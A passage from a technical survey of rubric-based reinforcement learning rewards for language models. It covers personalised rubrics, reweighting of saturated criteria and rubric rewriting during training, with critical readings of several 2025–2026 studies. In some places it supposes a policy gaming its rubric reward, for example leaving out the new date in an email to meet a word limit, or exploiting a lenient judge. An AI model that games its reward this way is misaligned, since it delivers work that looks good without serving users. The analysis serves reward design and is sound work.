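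Wang and colleagues tested P-GRPO on choosing a person's next film from four candidates. With Qwen3-8B, P-GRPO was 65.8% accurate, compared with 63.8% for GRPO. The reward was mostly for choosing the right film, so this result supports P-GRPO's baseline but is not evidence about rubrics.

PARPO's tests are closer to rubric training. The policy acts as a personal assistant that uses tools such as calendars and shopping sites. A judge scores its work for procedure, personalisation and initiative, using a list of points a good response should cover for that user. The personal reward combines a judge's evaluation with a learned model of the user's tastes. On the ETAPP benchmark, the full system with Qwen3-8B scored 0.833 out of 1, compared with 0.746 for GRPO and 0.779 for SkillRL, the strongest other method.

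The full system also has a memory of useful skills, so the comparison doesn't isolate the baseline. An ablation with Qwen3-4B comes closer:

| Version | ETAPP score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.771 |
| Separate advantages, no user history in the baseline | 0.725 |
| GRPO in place of PARPO | 0.723 |
| No personal reward | 0.721 |
| No skill memory | 0.701 |

In PARPO's ablation, normalising general quality and personal preference separately, a coarse form of normalising each criterion on its own, barely improved on GRPO. Almost all of PARPO's gain came from adding the user's history. If each group contained answers for only one user, that gain can't have come from correcting for a mixture of users. It might have come from discouraging whole groups of poor answers or from the different scaling, but the ablation doesn't separate the two. The table also gives only one score per version, with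 no measure of variation between training runs.

The criteria in ETAPP-Hard, the harder benchmark, may be flawed. A language model wrote each instruction and its list of personal points for one user, and the study then combined the instruction with all 16 profiles. The paper doesn't mention rewriting the points for the other 15 users. If they weren't rewritten, the judge applied one user's criteria to all 16. The reported gain on ETAPP-Hard, from 0.700 with GRPO to 0.798 with the full system, is therefore weaker evidence of personalisation.

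The full system with Qwen3-4B had the highest overall score on SJAgent, a benchmark built from merchants' data on a Chinese trading platform. But it scored 2.896 out of 4 for matching the merchant's profile, almost the same as another training method, GiGPO, which scored 2.894. The full system's lead came from other qualities, such as basing claims on traceable data.

### Shared and user-specific criteria

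Two managers' rubrics will usually have a lot in common. Writing each one separately wastes evidence, because a mistake found in one manager's emails often appears in another's. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Memory Rubrics*, therefore divide a rubric into a shared part and a user-specific part:

$$\mathcal R_u=\mathcal R_{\text{shared}}\cup\mathcal R_{\text{specific}}(u)$$

Their policy reads a user's past conversations in pieces and updates a written memory after each one. It then answers a question about the user from that memory, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The rubric covers five qualities of a memory update: completeness, timeliness, consistency, conciseness and relevance. Its criteria come from the policy's failures:

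1. A language model compares successful and failed attempts from several users. Failures that recur across users become shared criteria.
2. The model then examines one user's attempts alongside the shared criteria and looks for failures that these don't cover. It adds user-specific criteria only for qualities on which more than 30% of the attempts fail. If the shared criteria cover most of the user's failures, the specific part can stay empty.
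3. If at least 40% of users have the same specific criterion, it moves to the shared part.

For emails about late projects, a check for the new date would probably become a shared criterion. If only one manager's emails fail because they use internal project codes that her client doesn't know, avoiding those codes would belong in the part of the rubric specific to her. One simulated user in the study, Malia, changes her preferences often, so under her rubric any preference older than two conversations counts as out of date.

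The method gives the rubric to a frozen copy of the model and checks which tokens in a successful attempt become more likely as a result. It increases those tokens' advantage, by at most 14% with the study's settings. Failed attempts get the ordinary GRPO update, because Han and colleagues consider the rubric less reliable at identifying the cause of a failure. Since the rubric doesn't set the reward, a strict rubric can't lower one user's reward relative to another's, which avoids the problem of different scales.

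With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method answered 76.76% of questions correctly on the shorter version of PersonaMem, a benchmark with 20 simulated users. MemCoE, the best competing method, scored 67.47%. These figures may not come from the same questions. MemCoE's score corresponds to 112 correct answers out of the 166 questions left after removing the 423 training questions. The new method's score isn't possible with 166 questions but corresponds to 142 out of 185.

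The ablations of the two parts are easier to compare, since their scores also fit 185 questions:

| Version | PersonaMem, shorter | PersonaMem, longer |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 76.8% | 69.5% |
| Shared criteria only | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| User-specific criteria only | 66.5% | 63.0% |
| Both parts, without moving common criteria | 54.1% | 45.8% |

User-specific criteria added 6.5 points on the shorter version, or about 12 questions. In the last row, leaving common criteria in the individual rubrics did far more harm than removing either part altogether. This is hard to explain, especially as the rubric can change a token's advantage by only 14%. Han and colleagues conclude that the boundary between the parts matters more than their content. Large differences between training runs could also explain the result, and the table has only one score per version.

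Some of the benefit of user-specific criteria may not depend on the particular user. Removing these criteria lowered accuracy by about 4 points on average on PERMA, a benchmark with different users, compared with 5 on PersonaMem. The policy never trained on rubrics for the PERMA users and receives no rubric when answering questions, so the criteria must have taught it something that also helps with users it didn't train on.

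The benefit also varied between users. On PersonaMem, users with stable preferences gained more from their own criteria than users whose preferences changed often. For users whose preferences changed often and who had many conversations, their own criteria lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. The 20 users were split into four types, so each result depends on very few people.

### New criteria for each answer

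In *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the judge writes new criteria every time it scores an answer. The task is to respond to someone who wants emotional support or help with a social situation. The 2,780 users come from real chatbot conversations, but language models inferred their personalities and wrote their requests.

The judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scores three things: how well the answer understands the user's feelings, whether its style suits the user, and whether this user would find it supportive. For each, it reads the user's memories and persona, writes criteria and gives a score from 1 to 5. The method rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and takes their harmonic mean, which penalises uneven scores. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.7 but a harmonic mean of 0.54. A separate penalty discourages incoherent or needlessly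 long answers.

Writing new criteria each time adds noise. The method makes $3KG$ calls to the judge for a group of $G$ answers, where $K$ is the number of scoring rounds, so each answer apparently gets its own criteria. One answer might lose points for ignoring the user's pride in her work, while another is not scored on that criterion. The published prompt also shows the judge the answer before it writes the criteria, although in the paper's formula they depend only on the user and the request. The judge could therefore choose criteria that suit the answer.

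Averaging over several rounds or several criteria reduces this noise. Averaging eight independent rounds reduces a typical variation of 0.4 points to 0.14, but it doesn't remove a bias that appears in every round. Writing one set of criteria per request and using it for the whole group would make the answers directly comparable.

Zheng and colleagues tested the policies on users with personality profiles absent from training, and used one fixed set of criteria per request. The scores are averages out of 5, with Qwen3-8B as the policy:

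| Training reward | Same judge as in training | DeepSeek judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 3.64 | 2.82 |
| General empathy | 4.04 | 3.22 |
| Earlier personalised method, RLPA | 4.19 | 3.28 |
| New criteria, one round | 4.34 | 3.32 |
| New criteria, eight rounds | 4.44 | 3.38 |

The lead over the general empathy reward shrinks from 0.40 to 0.16 when a different judge scores the answers. Part of the improvement may therefore be specific to the judge used in training.

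Two further experiments tested the role of user information, both with the training judge. Hiding the users' memories from the judge during training lowered the trained policy's score from 4.34 to 4.02. Hiding the description of the situation, which isn't a preference, lowered it almost as much, to 4.03. In the other experiment, the trained policy scored 3.47 when it received another user's memories, so it clearly uses the memories it is given. With no memories, it still scored 4.20, 0.56 above the untrained policy, so most of the 0.70-point gain doesn't depend on the user's history.

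### Evidence from real users

There is much less evidence that personalised rubrics improve a trained policy than that they help rank existing answers. P-GenRM's policy experiment relied on three other models as judges. The memory study used benchmark answers about simulated users, had no human participants, and tested rubrics as rewards only indirectly.

In the PARPO study, 15 experts compared anonymous responses to 20 tasks and gave the full system the highest average score, with its largest lead in relevance to the user. However, they were judging on behalf of artificial users, and the comparison included the skill memory.

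In the empathy study, three trained annotators scored 30 answers. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.38 with the training judge's and 0.49 with the DeepSeek judge's, but only 0.12 with one another's. If outsiders agree so little about what would comfort a particular person, their scores can't establish whether the judge is right. None of these studies had users judge answers that the trained policy wrote for them.

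## Finding and reweighting criteria that no longer separate answers

A rubric can describe a good answer well and still give the policy little to learn from. In the late-project example, the criteria "states the new date" and "offers a remedy" had most of the weight but no effect on training.

### Why a fixed rubric loses signal

When the reward is a weighted sum, an answer's distance from its group's mean reward splits into one term per criterion. Let $v_{ik}$ be the verdict on answer $i$ for criterion $k$, $p_k$ the criterion's pass rate (the share of answers in the group that meet it) and $W$ the total weight. Then

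$$R_i-\bar R=\frac{1}{W}\sum_k w_k\,(v_{ik}-p_k)$$

If a criterion is saturated (every answer meets it) or unreached (no answer does), each verdict equals the pass rate, so the criterion's term is 0 whatever its weight. Otherwise, the verdicts have variance $p_k(1-p_k)$, which is largest when half the answers meet the criterion.

| Criterion | Weight | Pass rate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: new date | 3 | 1 | 0 |
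| B: cause | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C: remedy | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| D: under 150 words | 1 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

Only B and D are active. For email 1, B adds 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 and D adds 1 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.25. Dividing their sum by 8 gives 0.156, the same distance above the mean as before.

The problem can get worse as the policy improves. Suppose all four emails now give the cause, but none offers a remedy yet. Only D, the word limit, can still separate them. If one email is too long, it gets an advantage of −1.73 and the other three get +0.58. The policy then trains entirely on the word limit, which has the lowest weight in the rubric.

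Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, measured how common inactive criteria are before training. They sampled answers from Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct and Gemma 3 12B-IT to 1,300 prompts from HealthBench and their own dataset of questions about images, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. Between 17% and 26% of criteria were saturated, and 20% to 33% were unreached. A criterion's weight was almost uncorrelated with its variance, and about half of the criteria with the highest weights had no variance. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, found that an even higher share of criteria, 52% to 81%, got the same verdict for every answer in a group.

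### Logging and reading pass rates

The judge already produces the verdicts during training, so a developer only has to save and count them:

1. Save each verdict with its prompt, criterion, answer and training step. Mark unreadable verdicts as missing, not as failures.
2. For each group, compute every criterion's pass rate and variance, and the share of the rubric's weight on criteria with zero variance.
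3. Pool the verdicts from several groups for the same prompt before calling a criterion saturated or unreached.
4. Read some of the answers behind each extreme pass rate.

Pooling matters because the answers in a small group often all pass or all fail a criterion by chance. If the policy meets a criterion 90% of the time, all the answers will meet it in 66% of groups of four, 43% of groups of eight and 19% of groups of sixteen. Yazdani and colleagues sampled 48 answers per prompt and compared the pass rates in separate blocks of eight. The correlation between blocks was about 0.95 across all criteria, but only 0.71 for criteria with pass rates between 10% and 90%. Eight answers are therefore usually enough to identify criteria that almost all or almost no answers meet, but they give only a rough ranking of the rest.

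A pass rate depends on the judge as well as the policy, so it is important to read the answers. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete the content the criterion required. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 70%. In one case, a criterion required the model to ask where a patient lived, and the judge accepted a remark that guidelines differ between regions. A criterion like this can look saturated even though the policy has never met it.

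| Pass rate | Possible causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | The policy has learned it, or the judge accepts almost anything | Delete the required content and judge again |
| Near 0 | It is too hard, conflicts with another criterion, or the judge misreads it | Write an answer that meets it and judge that |
| In between | The answers differ, or the judge is inconsistent | Judge the same answers again |
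| Falling from near 1 | The policy is getting worse at it | Read the latest failures |

To test criterion C, the developer could write an email that offers the client a discount. If the judge doesn't count the discount as a remedy, the criterion needs rewording, and changing its weight won't help. Inconsistency may be less of a problem with a strong judge. When Yazdani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge the same answers three times, only 1.3% of verdicts differed from the majority.

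### Weighting by the completion gap

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CompoWorld*, train agents on tasks that involve several online services, such as moving a calendar event and then notifying everyone who signed up. After an initial imitation stage, their policy met most of the easy criteria but often failed to complete the whole task. They therefore give each criterion a weight based on its completion gap, $1-p_k$:

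$$w_k=\lambda+(1-p_k)$$

The constant $\lambda$ is 0.01 and keeps every weight above zero. The reward is still the weighted share of criteria met, but the weights are recalculated for each group of eight attempts.

This formula replaces the rubric's own weights. In the email example, B gets 0.51 and D gets 0.26, a ratio of about 2:1, which happens to match the original weights. A developer who wants to keep their original priorities can instead multiply the original weights by the gap. Ignoring $\lambda$, B then gets 2 × 0.5 = 1 and D gets 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, so the ratio rises from 2:1 to 4:1. The advantage of Email 3, which gives the cause but is too long, rises from +0.30 to +0.70.

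C keeps its full weight of 2 because its gap is 1, and it now holds 62% of the total weight. It still doesn't separate the emails, because none of them offers a remedy. Reweighting can't fix this, so the developer needs either an easier criterion or a direct comparison of how close each email comes to offering a remedy. The easier criterion could come from a rubric generator that is trained alongside the policy, as in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026).

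Weighting by the gap also makes the judge's rare mistakes more harmful. Suppose the judge wrongly counts an apology in email 4 as a remedy. C's pass rate becomes 0.25 and its weight 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. Email 4, one of the two worst, then earns 1.75 points, more than email 1's 1.25. With the original weights, the same mistake would only have tied the two emails. Yang and colleagues check their criteria with code, which makes such errors less likely than with a judge model.

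In a comparison of training with and without the new weights, the reweighted run started lower on an evaluation set (about 0.63 against 0.68), moved ahead around step 50 and reached 0.76 against 0.67 at step 140. The gap at the start, before the weights could have had much effect, suggests that either the scores are noisy or the two runs used different scoring formulas.

Results on outside benchmarks are less impressive. Reinforcement learning with the new weights improved on the imitation stage by only 1.2 points on average across eight benchmarks, and Yang and colleagues credit imitation with most of the total gain. Although the weighting was meant to help the model complete whole tasks, the final model scored 32.3% on AutomationBench, which counts only fully completed tasks, while a model trained by imitation alone scored 32.7%.

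### Weighting by how much answers differ

Tyagi and colleagues' method, POW3R, gives more weight to criteria on which answers differ, while keeping the human weights as a starting point. It first measures each criterion's contrast, $g_k=\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is tiny. It divides this by $\bar g$, the weighted average contrast of the criteria in the same category, such as truthfulness or style. The result sets a target for the factor that multiplies the human weight:

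$$\hat\alpha_k=\operatorname{clip}\left(0.5+0.5\,\frac{g_k}{\bar g},\ 0.67,\ 1.5\right)$$

Every factor starts at 1 and moves a fifth of the way to its target after each epoch, a full pass through the training prompts. Each category keeps the same total weight, so a category with many criteria can't dominate the reward.

If the four email criteria form one category, the factors for B and D move towards 1.5 and those for A and C towards 0.67. The active criteria's share of the weight would eventually rise from 38% to 57%, but B's weight stays twice D's, so the advantages don't change. Moving weight from inactive to active criteria scales up the differences between rewards, and GRPO cancels this scaling when it divides by the standard deviation.

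One of the main pieces of evidence for POW3R is Tyagi and colleagues' finding that its weights widened the spread of rewards within a group by 25% to 37%, before division by the standard deviation. Standard GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, so it benefits only if the weights also change the balance between active criteria. That balance can change between categories, since a category with one active criterion out of five gains more from the method than a category where all five are active.

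The table compares POW3R with plain GRPO, which uses the fixed human weights, and with a version that only balances the categories. Each score is a mean of three runs. GPT-5.4-nano was the judge in training, and GPT-5.4-mini was the judge in testing on the image questions. The HealthBench results are for its 500-prompt hard subset.

| Policy and test | Untrained | Plain GRPO | Balanced categories | POW3R |
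|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, images | 42.6 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, images | 46.8 | 49.5 | 50.4 | 51.6 |
| Gemma3-4B, images | 34.1 | 35.8 | 36.7 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench | 28.0 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, HealthBench | 27.8 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| Gemma3-4B, HealthBench | 24.3 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

POW3R beat plain GRPO by 1.6 to 3.1 points, but balancing the categories accounts for 0.8 to 1.7 of those points. The share of HealthBench answers with a perfect score rose from 3.8% to 5.4% with Qwen3-4B, barely changed with Qwen3-8B (4.5% to 4.6%) and fell slightly with Gemma3-4B (2.8% to 2.7%).

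Tyagi and colleagues also report that POW3R learns 2.5 to 4 times faster. In their image-question example, it reached a validation score of 46 by step 83, while balanced categories took 332 steps. But the factors are all 1 during the first epoch, so the two rewards are identical. With the published batch settings, an epoch of 8,000 prompts takes at least 250 steps. Unless "epoch" means something shorter here, the early lead can't come from reweighting and may reflect variation between runs.

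*Check Your Work* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, DIVA. It turns each prompt's checklist into a reward by weighting the score on each item by that score's variance across answers. With the yes-or-no verdicts in the email example, variance alone would weight B and D in a 4:3 ratio and remove A and C.

### Adjusting pools of similar criteria

Most criteria belong to a single prompt, so a criterion's pass rate rests on few verdicts. Fan and Yoon therefore adjust whole pools of similar criteria. Each criterion has one of four severity classes: nice-to-have, should-have, must-have or contraindication. Each training prompt also has a copy with one relevant fact changed, such as the patient's age, and a label records how this change affects the criterion. Criteria with the same class $h$ and the same label form a pool $g$, and each has the weight

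$$w_k=\omega_h\,e^{\tau_g}$$

Here $\omega_h$ is the base weight for the severity class and $\tau_g$ is the pool's adjustment. After each stage of training, a separate round of judging measures $L_g$, the pool's failure rate, and compares it with the average $\bar L$ across pools:

$$\tau_g\leftarrow\tau_g+\eta\,(L_g-\bar L)$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. Pools that fail more often than average gain weight, and the others lose it.

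Fan and Yoon limit these changes to preserve the rubric's priorities. With base weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the adjustment can at most double or halve a weight. This limit alone would still let a should-have rise to 4 while a must-have fell to 2, so another rule keeps the more severe class heavier. But that rule applies only among criteria with the same label, so a should-have with one label could still outweigh a must-have with another.

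Pooling gives more stable estimates but loses detail. If B and C are both should-haves in the same pool, C's failures also raise B's weight.

Fan and Yoon report that MetaRubric outperformed GRPO with a static judge by 6.0 to 20.4 points in accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical research test, and by 2.5 to 3.2 points on HealthBench-Hard. These results are for the whole method, which also checks answers for evidence, adds a question-answering reward and rewrites criteria, so they don't show how much the weights contributed.

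### Estimating difficulty and discrimination

Yazdani and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a model from item response theory, a branch of statistics for scoring tests. It treats an answer like a student and each criterion like a test question. The probability that answer $i$ meets criterion $k$ is

$$P_{ik}=\Phi\bigl(a_k(z_i-b_k)\bigr)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_i$ is the answer's overall quality. The difficulty $b_k$ is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination $a_k$ describes how sharply that chance rises with quality. The answer's reward is the value of $z_i$ that best explains all its verdicts, assuming that qualities follow a normal distribution around zero. A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and criterion, and training updates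 the network as new verdicts arrive.

Surprising verdicts count most in this model, because an answer that fails an easy criterion is probably poor and one that meets a hard criterion is probably good. If all criteria discriminate equally, the best weight for a criterion two units easier or harder than the answer's level is about 1.5 times the weight for one at that level.

Criteria on which every answer gets the same verdict also no longer cancel out, because the reward isn't a sum. Criterion C can change the distance between emails 1 and 2 even though both fail it, but it still can't separate emails 2 and 4, which have identical verdicts.

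The model assumes that one underlying quality makes every criterion more likely to be met. This assumption can fail for length and completeness, because an email that offers a remedy is more likely to exceed 150 words. The model also does not use the rubric's weights. In the simplest version that Yazdani and colleagues tested, every discrimination is 1 and the difficulty is $1-2p_k$. With a prior variance of 1, the estimated quality is 0.47 for email 1, −0.10 for emails 2 and 4, and −0.11 for email 3. Email 3 comes last because it fails the easier of the two active criteria, even though it gives the cause, which has twice the weight of the word limit.

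The next table shows the average share of available points earned on four datasets, calculated with the rubrics' original weights. The policy was Qwen3.5-4B and the judge was GPT-5.5. Each row reports one training run.

| Training reward | Score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 70.0 |
| Plain GRPO | 73.8 |
| DIVA | 73.1 |
| POW3R | 74.7 |
| Item response model, simplest version | 73.8–73.9 |
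| Item response model, parameters predicted from text | 75.2 |
| The same, updated during training | 75.5 |

DIVA did slightly worse than plain GRPO, and the simplest item response model did no better. The gain appeared only when a network predicted the parameters from text, and it didn't carry over to other policies. On the average share of criteria met, the full method was 1.7 points ahead of plain GRPO with Qwen3.5-4B, but only 0.1 ahead with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.2 behind with Qwen3.5-2B.

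Median answer length was lower than with plain GRPO in all 12 combinations of dataset and policy, by 11% to 48% on average depending on the policy. For the two policies whose scores barely changed, meeting about as many criteria in fewer words may be the more useful result. However, when Yazdani and colleagues simulated a judge that was lenient towards long answers, a simple count of criteria met preserved the correct advantages slightly better than their model did.

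The model can also reduce the amount of judging needed. Judging a criterion adds little information if its verdict is easy to predict, so the method can judge only the most informative criteria. With half the criteria, it scored within 0.1 points of plain GRPO with full judging. It also cut the time per training step by 24% to 29% on the two datasets where Yazdani and colleagues measured it.

### Changing what the rubric values

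One objection to reweighting is that the developer chose the weights for a reason. The email example shows how much the choice of method can matter:

| Weighting | B to D | Email 1 | Emails 2 and 4 | Email 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights, or POW3R with one category | 2:1 | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 |
| Completion gap alone | about 2:1 | +1.52 | −0.90 | +0.28 |
| Completion gap times original weights | 4:1 | +1.26 | −0.98 | +0.70 |
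| Variance alone | 4:3 | +1.68 | −0.76 | −0.15 |
| Simplest item response model | none | +1.73 | −0.56 | −0.60 |

All the methods reinforce email 1, but they disagree about whether to reinforce an email that gives the cause and runs too long.

Yang and colleagues point out that, even after reweighting, an answer earns the full reward only by meeting every criterion. The best possible answer is therefore the same under any positive weights, and reweighting only changes how the policy learns to produce it. But this defence of reweighting fails when no answer can meet every criterion.

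Suppose the policy can either offer a remedy or stay under 150 words, but not both. With the original weights, the remedy is worth 2 points and brevity 1, so the policy should learn to offer a remedy every time. Multiplying each weight by its criterion's completion gap makes the remedy worth $2(1-p)$ and brevity worth $p$, where $p$ is the share of emails that offer a remedy. The two are equal when $p$ is two-thirds. Above that point, short emails score higher, so the policy would keep leaving out the remedy about a third of the time.

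Limits on the weights reduce this problem but don't remove it. On POW3R's 1-to-5 scale, an active criterion with a weight of 3 can rise to 4.5 while an inactive one with a weight of 5 falls to 3.35. Developers who reweight should therefore test the policy on held-out prompts with the original weights, as Tyagi et al. and Yazdani et al. both did.

### Keeping saturated criteria as guards

A saturated criterion contributes nothing to the advantages in standard GRPO, so deleting it doesn't strengthen the training signal. Deleting it saves some calls to the judge, but also removes the penalty if the policy stops meeting the criterion.

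For example, the policy might start leaving out the new date to keep its emails short. With the original weights, such an email would lose 3 points for the missing date and gain 1 for brevity. If the developer had deleted A, the email would still gain the point for brevity but lose nothing for the missing date.

Weighting by the completion gap keeps A but gives it very little weight when failures first appear. If seven of eight emails state the date (A) and six of eight meet the word limit (D), the published formula gives A a weight of 0.135 and D a weight of 0.26. An email that omits the date to meet the limit therefore scores higher than one that includes the date but runs over. POW3R is safer because A keeps at least two-thirds of its original weight before rescaling. The item response model heavily penalises failure on an easy criterion, but when it scores only the most informative criteria,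 it would probably skip A and miss the failure.

The simplest safeguard is to keep saturated criteria at their original weights and reweight only the others. For a criterion as important as the date, the developer could go further and make it a hard rule, as in OpenRubrics. To reduce the number of judge calls, the developer could check saturated criteria in only one group out of ten, then go back to checking every group when a pass rate starts to fall.

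## Rewriting criteria while the model trains

If all four late-project emails state the new date and none offers a remedy, no change of weights will make those two criteria separate them. The rubric needs new criteria, and the answers the policy is writing now are good evidence of what to add. The methods in this section therefore add, split or replace criteria during training. Most of them follow a similar loop:

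1. The policy writes several answers to a prompt.
2. A model looks for differences between the answers that no criterion captures.
3. It proposes new criteria for those differences.
4. Filters remove proposals that are invalid, repeat an existing criterion or don't separate the answers.
5. The remaining criteria join the rubric, the judge scores the answers, and the policy trains as usual.

Suppose email 2 tells the client which parts of the project will still arrive on the original date, and email 4 doesn't. The two emails get the same verdicts on A, B, C and D, so they earn the same reward. A model that reads both might propose the criterion "says what will still arrive on time". With a weight of 2, this criterion would raise email 2 to 6 points out of 10, level with email 1, and leave email 4 on 4. OpenRubrics makes the same kind of comparison, but only once, before the policy trains.

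### Comparing answers from two policies

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, run this loop at every training step. Their method, OnlineRubrics, pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from a control policy. They tested both the policy from before training and the policy from the previous step as controls.

For each pair, o3-mini lists differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. Its instructions are to base every criterion on something in one of the two answers, and to favour answers that help the user over answers that game the rubric. A second prompt merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria per prompt. The original human-written criteria stay in place. In the published algorithm, the list of new criteria starts empty at each step, so a bad criterion affects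 only one update.

The method does not check whether a new criterion is correct, and one of the paper's examples shows the risk. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which Rezaei and colleagues present as a good point that the rubric overlooks. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on this difference would reward a false claim.

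Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for adding criteria. They assume that an answer's true quality is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, some of which are missing from the rubric. Let $g_U$ be the average policy update under the true reward and $g_R$ the average update under the rubric's reward. Then

$$\|g_U-g_R\|_2\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2}\;\|w_I\|_1$$

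The square root measures how sensitive the probabilities of the policy's answers are to its parameters, and $\|w_I\|_1$ is the total absolute weight of the missing criteria. If "says what will still arrive on time" is the only missing criterion and should have a weight of 2, adding it reduces the bound from twice the square root to zero.

The bound assumes that every criterion in the rubric is right. A wrong criterion with a weight of 2 would add as much to the bound as a missing one. The bound also counts a missing criterion in full even if every answer meets it and it would not change the update. Only criteria on which the answers differ are worth finding, so comparing answers is a reasonable way to find them.

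The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The table shows results after training on 1,500 everyday prompts. The held-out rubrics contain only human-written criteria. Arena-Hard tests models on difficult user requests.

| Added to the human-written rubric | Held-out rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
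| Nothing | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| The same general criteria for every prompt | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Criteria from pairs, initial policy as control | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Criteria from pairs, previous step as control | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The abstract's "up to 8%" apparently refers to the rise on AlpacaEval from 46.4 to 55.0. The length-corrected gain is only 2.4 to 3.5 points. On the held-out rubrics, the gain is about 2 points, and criteria from single answers did nearly as well. With 1,864 expert prompts in science and mathematics, the held-out score rose by a similar amount, from 39.2 to 41.5.

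Comparing pairs did help on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, but the single answers all came from the initial policy. The two setups therefore differed both in whether o3-mini saw a pair and in whether it saw what the policy was currently writing. A run with fixed criteria, written from pairs before training, would have shown whether the timing matters.

The previous-step control did about as well as the initial policy, even though two policies one step apart probably write very similar answers. This suggests that much of the useful information comes from the variety among current answers rather than from how the policy has changed since training began.

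### Keeping a pool of criteria

*DR Tulu* (2025) describes a research agent that searches the web, reads pages and has to cite evidence for every non-trivial claim. According to *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 wrote new criteria during the agent's training, based on the current answers and the existing rubric. The criteria go into a pool, and a filter removes the uninformative ones.

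A simple measure for such a filter is the variance of a criterion's scores across the group, which DIVA uses to set weights. But high variance doesn't make a criterion valid, because the scores on a vague criterion will also vary a lot if the judge's verdicts are close to random. A pool also allows a useful criterion to be reused when its prompt comes up again.

Guan and colleagues have the policy write the new criteria itself. For each prompt, their method, EvoRubric, works as follows:

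1. The policy writes eight answers.
2. The same model reads the answers, the original rubric and the stored criteria, and writes four alternative sets of new criteria.
3. A frozen copy of the model from before training, the verifier, rejects criteria that are factually wrong, impossible to check, redundant, trivial, or arbitrary about length or style.
4. GPT-OSS-120B, also frozen, judges the answers on the criteria that remain.

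The model earns a reward for its criteria as well as its answers. The reward for criteria depends mainly on the share that the verifier accepts, the share that separate the answers, and the set's agreement with the other three sets. Agreement is the correlation between a set's scores for the eight answers and the average of the other sets' scores. Only the set with the highest agreement can add criteria to the pool, which holds up to ten per prompt. Saturated criteria are removed from the pool, and the oldest are removed when the pool is full.

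The reward for an answer $y$ is

$$R(y)=S_{\text{base}}(y)+\tfrac12 S_{\text{stored}}(y)+\tfrac12 S_{\text{new}}(y)-p_{\text{len}}(y)$$

Each $S$ lies between −1 and 1, and $p_{\text{len}}$ penalises very long answers. The original criteria, in $S_{\text{base}}$, never change and account for half of the highest possible reward. In one example, the original rubric for a question about storing insulin covered temperature and duration. The sampled answers differed in their advice on handling, so the model added a criterion that rewards telling the user to roll cloudy insulin gently instead of shaking it.

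The table shows average scores on five benchmarks in medicine, writing and science, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The results for trained policies are means of three training runs.

| Rubric during training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 48.30 | 54.53 |
| Fixed, written by the untrained model | 52.90 | 59.05 |
| Changing, written by a separate untrained model | 53.19 | 59.07 |
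| Changing, written by the policy (EvoRubric) | 56.28 | 61.13 |

Rewriting the rubric with an untrained generator of the same size added almost nothing, but training the generator too produced a gain. A stronger generator also helped on one of the two medical tests. On HealthBench, the 8B policy scored 38.9 with the fixed rubric, 42.3 when GPT-4.1 wrote new criteria, and 45.1 with EvoRubric. On LLMEval-Med, GPT-4.1's changing criteria did no better than the fixed rubric, scoring 52.9 against 53.0, while EvoRubric scored 53.8. GPT-4.1's criteria cost about $186 per run.

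The reward for separating answers seems essential. Without it, EvoRubric's HealthBench score fell to 38.9, the same as with the fixed rubric.

### Changing the rubric when scores stop varying

OnlineRubrics and EvoRubric look for new criteria every time they train on a prompt, whether or not the rubric needs them. *EvoRubrics* (2026), a different method with a similar name, also updates its generator within every step, on the grounds that the policy changes too quickly for one update per epoch. RACE, the method in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, updates only when the scores show a problem. It uses one Qwen3-8B model as both policy and rubric generator and trains the two roles in separate phases.

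The study first tested a fixed schedule, following an earlier method, EvoLM, which switches roles every 50 steps. On 100 test prompts, the share of groups in which every answer got the same reward was 32% at step 200, between 27% and 29% from step 400 to step 800, and 44% at step 1,000. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8% to 61.0% between steps 500 and 1,000.

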